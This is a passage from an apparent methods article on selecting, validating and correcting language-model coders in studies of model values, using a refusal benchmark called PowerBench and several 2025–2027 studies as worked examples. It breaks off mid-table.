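primary coder's accuracy = (both right + only the primary right) / responses

second coder's accuracy = (both right + only the second right) / responses

The responses that both coders label correctly appear in both lines and cancel when we subtract. The responses that both label wrongly appear in neither. What remains is

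difference in accuracy = (disagreements won by the primary − disagreements won by the second) / responses

where a coder wins a disagreement if people give the response the same label. People therefore only need to label the responses on which the coders differ.

PowerBench's coders disagreed on 151 of 2,880 English responses. As a made-up example, suppose people sided with the primary coder on 100 of these and the second coder on 51. The primary coder would then be more accurate by (100 − 51) / 2,880, or 1.7 percentage points. A random sample of 151 English responses would contain only about eight disagreements, so it would give almost no evidence about which coder is better.

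The result measures the difference between the two coders' error rates, not the rates themselves. If the split is 100 to 51 in the primary coder's favor, the primary coder is wrong on at least 1.8% of responses and the second on at least 3.5%. If 200 of the labels they agree on are also wrong, the error rates rise to 8.7% and 10.4%, but the difference is still 1.7 points.

McNemar's statistic for this 100-to-51 split is 49² / 151 = 15.9, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84, as would any split of the 151 disagreements at least as uneven as 88 to 63. But if disagreements on the same request were perfectly correlated, the statistic would fall to about 3.2, so a team should resample whole requests before relying on the split.

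If there are too many disagreements to read, people can read a random sample of them. The estimated difference in accuracy is the disagreement rate multiplied by the difference between the shares of the sample that each coder got right. In the nationality arrangements, the coders disagreed on 7.1% of responses, or about 2,860. If people read 200 of these and judged the primary coder right on 120, the estimated difference would be 0.071 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 1.4 percentage points. The method also works for codes with more than two options, because disagreements in which both coders are wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy.

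Accuracy gives false refusals and missed refusals equal weight, but the error in a published refusal rate also depends on whether the two cancel out. Suppose the primary coder's 100 wins consist of 90 responses that only it called refusals, where people agreed, and 10 that only the second coder called refusals, where people disagreed. The primary coder alone marked 133 refusals and the second alone marked 18, so people confirmed eight of the second coder's. The disputed responses then contain 98 refusals, which means the primary coder marked 35 too many and the second marked 80 too few. Ignoring errors that both coders made, the primary coder overstates the refusal rate by 1.2 points and the second understates it by 2.8. The primary coder is better here on both accuracy and refusal rate, but a coder with more errors can still give the better rate if its errors cancel out.

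The people who label the disagreements shouldn't see either coder's label. Mixing in some responses on which the coders agreed helps keep people from assuming that every case is doubtful. Random human mistakes make the coders look closer in accuracy than they are. If people mislabel a fifth of the disputed responses at random, the expected gap between the coders shrinks to three fifths of its true size. Consistently misreading a rule is worse, because it can make the less accurate coder look better.

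### PowerBench's six candidates

Martorell and colleagues chose their primary coder in a more common way, by comparing candidates' labels with human reference labels. They gave six models the 60 human-labelled transcripts, with the same codebook and settings. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Candidate | Match with human majority (of 60) | Refusals found (of 28) | Non-refusals recognised (of 32) | Kappa (95% interval) |
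|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 52 | 26 | 26 | 0.74 (0.55–0.90) |
| deepseek-v4-flash-0731 | 52 | 25 | 27 | 0.73 (0.55–0.90) |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 52 | 25 | 27 | 0.73 (0.56–0.90) |
| qwen3.7-plus | 50 | 21 | 29 | 0.66 (0.46–0.83) |
| glm-5.3-flash | 48 | 19 | 29 | 0.59 (0.38–0.79) |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 47 | 18 | 29 | 0.56 (0.33–0.76) |

Three candidates tied, each coding 52 of the 60 transcripts correctly. The last-placed model, gemini-3.7-flash, may be no worse than they are. Deepseek-v4-flash found seven more refusals than gemini-3.7-flash but recognised two fewer non-refusals, and two equally accurate coders would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time. A sample of 60 transcripts can reveal a very poor coder but is too small to rank six reasonable ones.

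The ranking also depends on the proportion of refusals in the sample. Nearly half of these transcripts are refusals, which favours coders that are good at finding them. The bottom three candidates were better than the top three at recognising non-refusals, which are far more common in the full study. Applying the table's error rates to the full study would not properly correct for this. Deepseek-v4-flash wrongly flagged five of the 32 non-refusals, or 16%. At that rate, false refusals alone would account for almost all of the 16.0% refusal rate it reported in English. The sample's non-refusals are evidently harder to code than usual, probably because the researchers balanced the sample using a model coder's labels.

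Martorell and colleagues broke the tie by choosing deepseek-v4-flash. It was the cheapest of the three, which matters with nearly half a million responses to code. In a manual review, it also applied the rule about redirecting the user to another goal in cases where gpt-5.4-nano did not.

The second reason is good in principle, because the codebook says that such responses are refusals and the researchers are entitled to decide what their own rule means. But they don't say how many cases they reviewed, and the advantage doesn't show up in the 60 transcripts, where the two models have identical scores. They could have measured it by having one person label the 151 disagreements blind, which would have taken fewer labels than the 180 that the 60 transcripts required.

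### Can a model replace a human coder?

Being the best of six candidates doesn't make a coder good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model is as useful as one more human coder. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the researcher then takes these steps:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, compare how well the model and that person match the remaining people.
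2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of using a model.
4. Repeat for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

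Calderon and colleagues rank models by averaging each model's share from the second step over all the people. They tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of these at least one model passed with some version of the prompt.

The basic test can be too lenient for a rare code. Suppose three people label 100 responses and all mark the same five as harmful, while a model marks none. The model ties with each person on 95 responses and loses on five, so its share of ties and wins is 0.95 and the person's is 1.00. With an allowance of 0.10, the model passes against all three people even though it found none of the harmful responses. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for codes with uneven rates, which a study of rare values would need.

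A newer variant, *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by using a chance-corrected coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha. It was also designed for projects in which different people label different items, as often happens with crowdworkers. The test draws a random set of items with replacement, picks three human labels for each, and calculates alpha. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and calculates alpha again. The test repeats this several hundred times, and the model passes if alpha falls by no more than the allowed amount in at least 95% of the repetitions.

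By default, the allowed loss is a tenth of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − human alpha). The people who labelled PowerBench's transcripts had an alpha of about 0.62, so replacing one of them with a model may lower alpha by at most about 0.04. In the example of the five harmful responses, human alpha is 1, so no loss is allowed. The model that finds nothing fails because replacing one person with it lowers alpha to 0.48.

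In simulations with 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate models. Yes-or-no codes need more items than codes with several options, so PowerBench's 60 transcripts would probably be too few.

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model could use the best of up to five prompting methods, the number rose to 95, though some of the increase may come from having more attempts. One dataset of images allowed a direct check because its correct answers were known. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

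Both tests use people's shared judgement as the standard, so neither can reveal an error that the people share. If people barely agree, a model that labels at random can pass the newer test, so Omar and colleagues advise using it only when human agreement is at least 0.2. A model can also pass by following the majority view while disagreeing with a smaller group of coders, so Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group if the study needs to represent both.

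### Agreement depends on which people

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows how much the choice of human raters can matter. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 computer systems, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A language model rated them too. Its correlation with the experts' average was between 0.43 and 0.61, depending on the quality rated, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

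The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since each one's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at 0.61 to 0.63. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model did, so the experts and crowdworkers must have been rating different things despite having the same instructions.

Relying on crowdworkers' labels could easily lead to a poor choice of coder. Narayanan tried six sizes of the same model, and as size increased 64-fold, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55. The average correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. A team that had only the crowdworkers' labels would have found no reason to prefer the largest model to the smallest.

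Narayanan suggests checking whether the human ratings vary across whatever the study compares. Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. A study of values can likewise check whether people's labels differ at all between the studied models or languages. If they don't, the labels may help little in choosing a coder for those comparisons, although there may also be no true difference to find.

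This is a single dataset, and the procedures differed as well as the people, because the experts saw one another's scores before their second round. The comparison also doesn't establish that the experts were right. But a claim that a coder "agrees with humans" is incomplete without a description of who the humans were and how they worked.

### A different coder for each code

A model that codes one value well may code another badly. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, studied a GPT-4o agent that helped young adults reflect on their careers. They needed to label 17,930 conversation turns on 12 measures, including whether the agent had praised the participant or challenged their thinking. Two people coded 200 turns, and four candidate models coded the turns on which the two people agreed.

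Several candidates did well on most measures, but on "challenge", Claude Sonnet 5 had a kappa of 0.85 with the human labels, while the other three had 0.20, 0.32 and 0.39. This measure required coders to decide whether a doubt came from the agent or from the participant, which the human coders also found difficult, with a kappa of only 0.34. The primary coder was Claude Sonnet 5 for "challenge" and "insight", and the mid-priced gpt-5.6-luna-pro for the other ten measures.

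The comparison with people favors the models, because the human labels include only turns on which both people agreed. This excluded the hardest cases when the models were compared with people, but not when the people were compared with each other. The kappa of 0.85 is also imprecise. The published agreement figures imply that the two people agreed on only two or three examples of "challenge", so changing one label could change the kappa considerably.

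Using different models for different codes also makes the codes harder to compare. Nepal and colleagues report that after a participant took a position, the agent affirmed it 42 times as often as it challenged it. One model counted the affirmations and another counted the challenges, so the ratio partly reflects how strict each model is. A difference in strictness can't explain all of a gap this large, but it would make a ratio of two or three hard to interpret.

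With many codes and small samples, picking the top-scoring model for each code would mean picking some models partly because they scored well by chance. Nepal and colleagues limited this by using one model for every code where it met a minimum standard and switching only where it failed, which seems a sensible default.

### Keeping coders away from their own responses

*Self-preference* is a model's tendency to favour its own writing. If the coder is also one of the studied models, self-preference can raise or lower its own rate without changing the others', which distorts comparisons between models. Two of PowerBench's candidates for primary coder, grok-4.3 and qwen3.7-plus, were also among its 24 studied models. Either would have coded 20,664 of its own responses.

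The simplest way to avoid having a model code its own responses is to choose a primary coder that isn't one of the models being studied. If that isn't possible, another model can code the primary coder's responses. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same question, different history*, where they asked 11 models about disputed inventions, such as whether Popov or Marconi invented the radio. GPT-4o mini coded the other ten models' answers, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite coded GPT-4o mini's.

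Using a different primary coder for GPT-4o mini than for the other studied models prevents self-preference, but it could also affect the comparison between models. The size of this effect depends on the code. The two coders agreed almost perfectly on which inventors an answer named, with a kappa of 0.95 over 190,607 decisions, so the change of coder can hardly affect that measure. They disagreed on 3.0% of answers about whether the answer presented one inventor as the settled choice and left out every rival. If those disagreements all went one way, the change of coder could shift GPT-4o mini's rate by three percentage points, which is large compared with the average rate of 4.6% across all models.

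Guey and colleagues already have the labels to avoid this problem. Gemini coded the outputs of GPT-4o mini and of the nine models that did not serve as coders, so ten of the 11 models have a common coder. A comparison that involves GPT-4o mini should use Gemini's labels.

When coders on a panel skip their own responses, some responses can end up with fewer coders than others. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six models in nine languages about moral dilemmas such as paying an official for a permit. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini then coded the style of reasoning. Each skipped its own responses, so those three models' responses had two coders, while those of Llama, DeepSeek and Grok had three.

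When coders disagreed, Powdthavee used the lower category, which indicated less attention to how institutions work. If this means the lowest category that any coder chose, a third coder makes a low result more likely. For example, if each coder independently gives a response the higher of two categories 80% of the time, the response ends up in the higher category 64% of the time with two coders and 51% with three. Comparisons between languages are fairly safe because every language has the same six studied models, but comparisons between models would not be.

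Neither study's rule prevents a model from coding the answers of another model from the same developer. GPT-4o mini coded the answers of GPT-5.3, another OpenAI model. In PowerBench, the primary coder has the same developer as deepseek-v4-pro, and reading the disagreements wouldn't rule out that it favours that model. If the primary coder missed some of deepseek-v4-pro's refusals and the more lenient second coder missed them too, those errors would be among the responses that both marked "not a refusal". People would need to label a sample of those responses for deepseek-v4-pro and for an unrelated model, then compare the error rates.

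### Stability and missing labels

A candidate should also give the same labels when it codes the same responses again. When Martorell and colleagues restricted deepseek-v4-flash to a single provider, one label changed, and that moved its kappa by more than any difference among the three tied candidates. A choice between them based on kappa would therefore have depended partly on how a server happened to be running. A small repeat run can rule out an inconsistent candidate before people spend time on it.

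The primary coder's continued availability also matters. Wu (2026) records in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI withdrew the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from its API in February 2026 without providing a fixed copy. A team that had used that version as its coder could no longer code new responses in the same way or repeat the old run. A dated version is safer than one the developer keeps updating, and a model whose weights the team can download is safer still.

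Missing labels should count against a candidate, especially if they are more common in some conditions than in others. In SciIntBench, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to return a valid label nine times as often as GPT-5.5 did. If they are otherwise equally good, GPT-5.5 is the better primary coder.

### One coder or a majority

A team could let several good candidates vote instead of choosing one. If three coders were each right on 87% of responses and made independent errors, their majority would be right on 95%. Martorell and colleagues tried this with their three tied candidates, each of which had 52 matches out of 60. The majority had 51, whereas independent errors would have given about 57. A panel of five also had 51. Kohli's nine models likewise gained almost nothing from voting, because their errors overlapped.

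Voting can also overrule the only coder that recognises a rare code. Gpt-5.4-nano agreed best with people on PowerBench's harmfulness code, but its panel of three had a kappa of zero, presumably because the other two outvoted it. The voting threshold therefore matters as much as which models are on the panel. Parikh's panel of six, for instance, needed only three votes to count a code.

Results are less clear when the votes come from one model with different prompts. Omar and colleagues found that this kind of voting passed their test in 41% of combinations, compared with 37% for the best single prompting method they tried on every model. Voting raised GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate from 41% to 53%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed more often with worked examples alone (80%) than with voting (70%). Calderon and colleagues found that worked examples generally helped but that voting brought no similar benefit.

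These results conflict less than they seem to. A vote over prompts can remove errors caused by a particular wording, and a vote over models can remove errors peculiar to one model, but neither removes errors that all the prompts or models share. How much a vote helps depends on which kind of error is most common, and a team can find out only by testing the vote against human labels. A panel of three costs roughly three times as much as one coder of similar price, so it is worth using only if the gain is clear.

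### Fixing the rule before seeing the results

Several candidate coders may be equally defensible but lead to different findings. If researchers see those findings before choosing, they can pick the coder that supports their hypothesis, perhaps without noticing. With three candidates and a true difference of zero between the studied models, the probability that at least one candidate gives a "significant" result at the 5% level could approach 15%, depending on how much the candidates' errors overlap. Researchers can avoid this by writing down the selection rule before they compare any studied models.

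The rule for choosing the primary coder has to be precise. Nepal and colleagues fixed theirs before looking at the candidates' scores, but they worded it in two ways. In the main text, a model qualifies if its kappa with the human labels is no more than 0.05 below the kappa between the two human coders. In an appendix, it has to match or exceed the human kappa. For "insight", the human kappa was 0.54 and Claude Sonnet 5's was 0.50, so Claude Sonnet 5 qualifies under the first wording. No candidate qualifies under the second. The second wording would also have disqualified gpt-5.6-luna-pro for open questions, where its kappa was 0.87 and the human kappa was 0.90.

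A good rule also covers the case where every candidate fails. Powdthavee committed in advance to testing a hypothesis about reasoning styles only if the coders' kappa reached 0.70. It was 0.41 in the first study and 0.49 in the second, so Powdthavee did not run the planned test and labelled the remaining analysis exploratory.

That analysis also shows why researchers need to think about how they resolve disagreements between coders. When the coders disagreed, Powdthavee chose the lower category to work against the predicted effect, that reasoning would vary more across languages when a dilemma involved institutions. Powdthavee found no such increase and suggests this was because 74% of the responses to those dilemmas fell into the lowest category, leaving little room for variation. But the tie-break also pushed responses into low categories, so it made a false negative more likely while guarding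 against a false positive.

### Changing the primary coder means recoding everything

If a team discovers after the main coding that another model is better, the team has to recode the whole collection with that model, because mixing codes from two models can create contrasts that would not appear in either model's codes alone.

In PowerBench, both coders put the Spanish refusal rate about one percentage point above the English one. If the team had used the second coder for English and the primary coder for Spanish, it would have reported 12.0% and 17.0%, a difference of five points. Correcting only the labels in the shared sample causes the same problem. In PowerBench, this would change the rates of five studied models and leave the other 19 unchanged.

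Wu faces the same problem in coding posts on X, rather than model responses, by people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o available. GPT-4o mini coded 61,846 posts before the reliability tests were complete. So far, five models and one person have coded 200 posts for the reasons people gave. For the six main reasons, kappa between the person and the models' majority ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. Wu says the full collection will be coded again if further tests favour a different primary coder.

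That is the right commitment, but publishing the findings before testing the candidate coders is expensive and also risky, because whoever decides on the new coder will know which published results might change. Testing the candidates on a few hundred posts first would have avoided this.

### A decision procedure

The following order puts the cheap checks first and saves human labelling for the questions that only people can answer.

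1. **Write the rule.** List the candidates, the minimum standard for each code, the treatment of missing labels, the tie-breakers and what happens if no candidate qualifies. Do this before comparing any studied models.
2. **Remove unsuitable candidates.** Leave out studied models and, where possible, other models from their developers. Prefer versions that will remain available.
3. **Check stability.** Run each candidate twice on a few hundred responses from every language or condition. Drop those that often change their labels or fail to return one.
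4. **Collect human labels.** Have at least three people label 100 or more responses, and more for a rare code. Choose people whose judgement the study intends to reproduce, and measure their agreement with one another.
5. **Apply the minimum standard to each code.** Keep one coder for all codes unless it fails on some of them. If no candidate meets the standard for a code, revise the code or leave it out.
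6. **Compare the remaining candidates on their disagreements.** Let them code the same few thousand responses, then have people label 150 to 200 of the disputed ones without seeing the candidates' labels. Check who wins more often, whether the errors balance, and whether the result holds for each studied model and language.
7. **Choose.** If the difference is larger than chance can explain, take the more accurate candidate, unless its errors would distort the rates or contrasts that the study reports. Otherwise use the tie-breaker from the first step, such as price. The runner-up makes a good second coder, preferably if it comes from another developer.
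8. **Code the whole collection with the chosen coder and the final codebook.** If later evidence favours another coder, recode everything and publish the results from both.

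## Testing whether the findings survive a change of coder

PowerBench's English refusal rate is 16.0% with the primary coder and 12.0% with the second, so a reader can't assume either figure is accurate. But Martorell and colleagues mainly report contrasts, such as how much more often models refuse an AI agent than a person. A contrast can stay the same even when both rates change, depending on where the coders make their errors.

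### From coding errors to rates

The responses that a coder labels as refusals include the true refusals it recognises and the other responses it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

On the 60 transcripts that people labelled, PowerBench's primary coder recognised 93% of the refusals (its sensitivity) and 84% of the non-refusals (its specificity). If a studied model truly refused 15% of requests, a coder with these error rates would report

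0.15 × 0.93 + 0.85 × 0.16 = 0.276

The coder would miss about one refusal in every 100 responses but add about 14 false ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect coder overstates low rates and understates high ones. With these error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.07), or about 70%. Most codes in values studies are much rarer than that, so false positives are usually the bigger problem.

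The same formula can be rearranged as

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

If the coder makes errors at the same rates on two studied models, the last term cancels when we subtract one model's observed rate from the other's. The observed gap is then the true gap multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as Youden's J. Here J is 0.93 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.77, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 7.7.

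Error rates that are the same in every group therefore shrink the differences between groups, but don't reverse them unless the coder is worse than random. If a difference shrinks to 0.77 of its true size, a study needs about 1 / 0.77², or 1.7, times as many responses to detect it. With fewer responses, the study may miss a real difference.

### Errors that differ between studied models

Now suppose that two studied models both refuse 15% of requests and the coder's sensitivity is 0.93 for both. Its specificity is 0.84 on the first model's responses and 0.90 on the second's, perhaps because the first model adds more warnings to its answers. The coder's labels then give refusal rates of 27.6% for the first model and 22.5% for the second, a difference of five points even though the true rates are equal. If the second model truly refused 18%, its measured rate would be 24.9%, and the first model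 would still appear to refuse more often.

When a code is rare, unequal specificity distorts the results far more than unequal sensitivity. In this example, a six-point gap in specificity affects the 85% of responses that are not refusals and creates a contrast of 5.1 points, while a six-point gap in sensitivity would affect only the 15% that are refusals and create a contrast of 0.9 points.

Findings can change with the coder even when overall accuracy is high. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse reactions, in which three coders read the notes on 10,000 patients. The true effect was 1.0 on the scale of their regression.

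| Simulated coder | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions among treated patients, 1% among others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions among treated patients, 30% among others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate coder gave the estimate of the drug's effect that was closest to the true value. The other two coders were almost equally accurate, but one underestimated the effect by more than half and the other overestimated it.

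Real coders can also be much better at judging one model than another. Fiedler (2026) had two models mark the exam answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. In biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, which is close to guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen's. The other coder, Gemma 4 31B, was also worse at judging Gemma 3 (0.18, against 0.53 for Qwen), so using both coders would not have exposed the problem. The gaps in mathematics were smaller and could be due to chance.

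### PowerBench's contrasts under both coders

Martorell and colleagues tested whether their contrasts on the power-grabbing requests depended on the coder. For each of the five double-coded models, they compared the refusal rate in 15 conditions (14 nationality arrangements and the AI-agent version) with the rate for the plain English requests, once with each coder's labels. Of these 75 contrasts, 71 had the same sign under both coders, and the two sets of contrasts correlated at 0.87.

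Contrasts between languages, calculated here from the published rates for all power-shifting requests, help explain this stability. Changing the coder alters a contrast only if the gap between the coders is wider in one condition than in the other.

| Language | Points above English, primary coder | Points above English, second coder | Gap between the coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
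| Portuguese | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Spanish | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Swahili | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| French | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Chinese | 6.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Hindi | 8.2 | 7.4 | 4.8 |

The refusal rate is three to five points higher under the primary coder than under the second in every language. Because this gap is similar across languages, no contrast with English changes by more than 1.1 points. The ranking changes only between languages with similar rates. German has a slightly higher rate than Swahili under the primary coder and a slightly lower one under the second, and the same happens with Spanish and Portuguese.

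The contrast between English and Hindi changed by less than one point when the coder changed, although the coders disagreed on 5.2% of the English responses and 7.5% of the Hindi ones. It changed so little because most disagreements in both languages went the same way. If all the English disagreements had gone one way and all the Hindi ones the other, it would have changed by nearly 13 points, so raw agreement alone could not have guaranteed a small change.

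A comparison between studied models depends more on the coder. Under the primary coder, deepseek-v4-pro refuses 11.8% of the English requests and the other four models average 17.1%, a gap of 5.3 points. Under the second coder, deepseek-v4-pro still refuses less often, but the gap shrinks by more than half, to 2.4 points. If the disagreements are independent, this change of 2.9 points has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it is probably not due to chance.

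#### What the test leaves out

One of PowerBench's main findings is that models are biased against the United States when it stands to lose power. This finding comes from swapping the countries of the user and the affected party, but all 75 contrasts use the plain English requests as the baseline, so none of them tests it directly. Many contrasts may also keep their sign when the coder changes just because refusals rise when a request mentions nationalities. Across all power-shifting requests, the rise is 6.6 points under one coder and 6.4 under the other.

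The differences from swapping countries are much smaller. When Martorell and colleagues compared the American and Chinese sides, the average refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 points for any type of request. The gap between the coders varied by 1.8 points across languages. If it varied as much between the two directions of a swap, changing the coder could erase or reverse the result. This is possible because the coders can see the affected party's nationality. The second coder labelled both directions of seven of the nine country pairings, so the researchers could publish those contrasts without new coding.

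#### Bias that both coders share

A contrast can also survive a change of coder because the coders share an error. Suppose the studied models often tell an AI agent to get its operator's approval and then help anyway. If both coders mistook many of these responses for refusals, they would agree that the models refuse AI agents more often than they refuse people, but part or all of that contrast would come from their shared error.

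Checking whether the coder's error rate differs between conditions requires human labels in each condition, but PowerBench's 60 human-labelled transcripts are all responses to the plain English requests. If the coder wrongly flagged 16% of non-refusals in one condition and 10% in another, people would need to label about 490 non-refusals from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

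### When averages are steadier than single labels

The best evidence for trusting contrasts comes from a study in which the coders often disagreed about individual passages. *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) examines how cognitive scientists write about Bayesian models, which describe the mind as weighing evidence by the rules of probability. Some present these models as descriptions of what the brain actually does (realism), others as useful mathematical tools. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview rated how realist each of 6,858 quotations from 210 articles was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

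Alpha was 0.76 for single quotations grouped into seven levels of realism. When the researchers estimated a score for each article, the scores from every pair of coders correlated at 0.96 or 0.97. Each article supplied about 33 quotations on average, so errors in opposite directions largely cancelled. On average, Claude rated quotations 4.6 points lower than GPT-5.1 did, and Gemini rated them 4.1 points lower, but a constant shift doesn't affect the ranking of articles.

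The improvement is partly due to the change of measure, because a constant difference between coders lowers alpha but doesn't affect a correlation. The study's main contrast is therefore more convincing. Articles on perception and movement scored 8.8 points higher than articles on higher-level thought, and the difference stayed between 8.5 and 9.0 whichever coder the researchers left out. The 8.5 and 9.0 figures each average two coders, which implies that the contrasts for single coders ran from about 8.4 to 9.4. The main contrast in the Moltbook study also kept its direction under the second coder, though it shrank considerably.

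Averaging cancels errors only when they go in both directions. If all three models read technical writing about neurons as more realist than its authors intended, averaging 33 quotations per article would give a more precise score with the same bias. Kucuk and colleagues acknowledge that their coders may share biases from training. One expert provided all the reference labels, so the study also can't measure how well experts agree with one another.

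### "LLM hacking"

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a much larger study, *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models relabel texts for 37 social science coding tasks. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a code was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and with each model's labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels changed whether the difference was statistically significant or reversed a significant difference. They use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions that come from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether intended or not.

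Labels from the best models then tested led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases, compared with about half for the smallest models and 53% for random labels. The 31% is the average of two error rates. With GPT-4o's labels, 26% of the tests that should have found no difference found one. Of the tests that should have found a difference, 32% missed it and 4% found a significant difference in the opposite direction.

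More accurate coders generally led to fewer errors, but one task still had a 50% error rate with labels that had an F1 of 0.93. Agreement between the original human coders did not predict which tasks had low error rates. Errors were most common when the human result was borderline. The false positive rate reached nearly 70% when the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05.

These findings conflict less with PowerBench's than they seem to, because PowerBench tests only whether a contrast keeps its sign. Of its 75 contrasts, 4 (5%) did not. Reversals were also rare in the larger study, at 4% for GPT-4o. The two measures aren't equivalent, since PowerBench compares two models and the larger study compares a model with people. Still, both suggest that a change of coder often alters the size or significance of a contrast but seldom reverses it.

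The 31% is also only a rough guide to other studies. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human coders disagreed, which probably made coding easier than usual. They also treated the remaining human labels as perfect, so some of the models' "errors" may be human ones. About half of the hypotheses compared texts that contained a keyword with texts that did not, and these comparisons may be unusually vulnerable to error because the keyword itself could influence the coder. GPT-4o was the strongest model they tested, and current models are considerably more capable.

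#### Later tests

Yang and Wang replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight models. The first study, a trial of a reading programme in American schools, originally found an effect of 0.44 on pupils' writing. The models' labels gave smaller effects, from 0.19 to 0.35, much as the formula for equal errors would predict. All were still significant. The model whose scores best matched the human ones did not give the largest effect.

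The second study asked whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. Human labels showed that it does, but labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result. The coders disagreed on 29% to 66% of the news items, which would have been a clear warning. All eight models were freely downloadable, and stronger models might have agreed more.

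Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tested whether false findings carry over to a new coder. They used two tasks with nothing to find. One was detecting AI-written reviews among peer reviews from 2020, before the public had access to tools that could write them. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, they took each case that produced a false effect and reran it on the next model released. The effect disappeared in 73.9% of these cases on one task and 72.7% on the other.

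A second coder would therefore have caught most of these false findings but missed about a quarter. However, these figures depend on a lenient threshold for counting an effect. In the other task, which compared the calories in two days of food diaries, a model counted as showing an effect if it chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs, whereas statistical significance would have required 59%.

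Changing the instructions is another way to change the coder. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) reports a test in which seven models each labelled 3,000 tweets under twelve versions of the task. Median kappa was 0.91 when the version stayed the same and 0.76 when it changed. Comparing two coders that receive identical instructions doesn't show how much a finding depends on those instructions.

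### Correcting the results with human labels

If people label a sample, researchers can estimate the coder's error rates and work backwards from the observed rate. The standard formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, is

estimated true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first model in the earlier example, the correction gives (0.276 − 0.16) / 0.77, or 15%, which is correct. But if the researchers measured the error rates only on that model and used them for both, the second model's estimate would be (0.225 − 0.16) / 0.77, or 8.4%. The true rate is 15% for both models, so the correction would widen the false contrast from 5.1 percentage points to 6.6. Fiedler found a real case where using the same error rates for two models reversed a comparison, while the confidence interval suggested a clear result. Researchers who want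 to correct a contrast therefore need human labels for each model or condition they study.

The human sample also has to resemble the full collection. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the sample contains a different share of refusals, as long as the coder's error rates are the same in both. PowerBench's 60 transcripts don't meet this condition because their non-refusals were unusually hard to code. Correcting the 3.1% refusal rate for self-empowerment requests with the error rates from those transcripts gives about −17%, which is impossible.

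This kind of correction cannot help when the coder finds nothing, because the formula can then only return zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of conversations in which an automated judge flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

#### Using a random sample directly

A safer method doesn't assume constant error rates. People label a random sample from each group, and the researcher adds the average difference between human and model labels to the model's overall rate:

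corrected rate = coder's rate in the full collection + (human rate in the sample − coder's rate in the sample)

If the coder's rate is 27.6% overall and 29.0% in the sample, where the human rate is 16.4%, the corrected rate is 27.6 − (29.0 − 16.4) = 15.0%. Newer versions of this correction give the coder's labels less weight when those labels are poor. Two methods that Baumann and colleagues tested, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, extend the correction to regressions and to samples in which some texts were more likely to be chosen than others.

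The human sample largely determines the precision. The table shows the margin of error for a true rate of 15% when people label 500 responses and the model labels a very large collection. Both coders have a sensitivity of 0.93.

| Method | Coder with specificity 0.84 | Coder with specificity 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
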